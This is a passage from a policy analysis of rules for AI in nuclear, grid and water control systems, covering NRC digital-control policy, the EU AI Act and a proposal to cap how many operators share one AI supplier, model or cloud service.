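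The policy has become more flexible. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk estimates to justify their designs, even those without a separate automatic backup for a safety function. The commissioners approved an edited version on 25 May 2023, according to NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Control*.

Little data exists for such estimates. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026), a study done for the regulator, examines the record of digital controls at US plants. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) reports that the risk remains hard to quantify because operating experience is limited and plants don't classify failures consistently. AI controls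 would have even less operating experience.

Nuclear regulators have published principles for AI but no rules. A joint paper by the Canadian, British and US regulators, CNSC, ONR and NRC (2024), states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance. NEI Magazine's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that the joint paper covers how to manage an AI according to its autonomy and the consequences if it fails.

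The binding EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and make the systems robust, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. They must also report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it.

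These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the National Law Review reported. The Act may also not cover many of the relevant systems. For example, an AI that schedules pumps to save money may not count as a safety component, even though 300 copies of it could disturb a grid.

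None of these rules measures how far separate operators depend on the same AI. The NRC's policy comes closest in method because it requires applicants to look for shared software defects, but only within one facility. Thapa and colleagues recommend mapping shared dependencies and listing the components of each AI system, as a research and policy goal. The standards NERC is writing for data centres deal with many sites reacting together, but they cover the sites' electricity use, not their control software.

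Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to keep registers of their technology suppliers, which supervisors use to identify suppliers that many institutions rely on. An infrastructure regulator could similarly ask each operator for its AI supplier, model version, cloud service and fallback, then calculate how much of the region's supply could be lost if any one supplier, model or cloud service failed. It could apply the test that grid operators already use for power lines and require the region to keep working after losing any one supplier. If a region had twenty water works and needed twelve, no more than eight could depend on the same supplier, model or cloud service.
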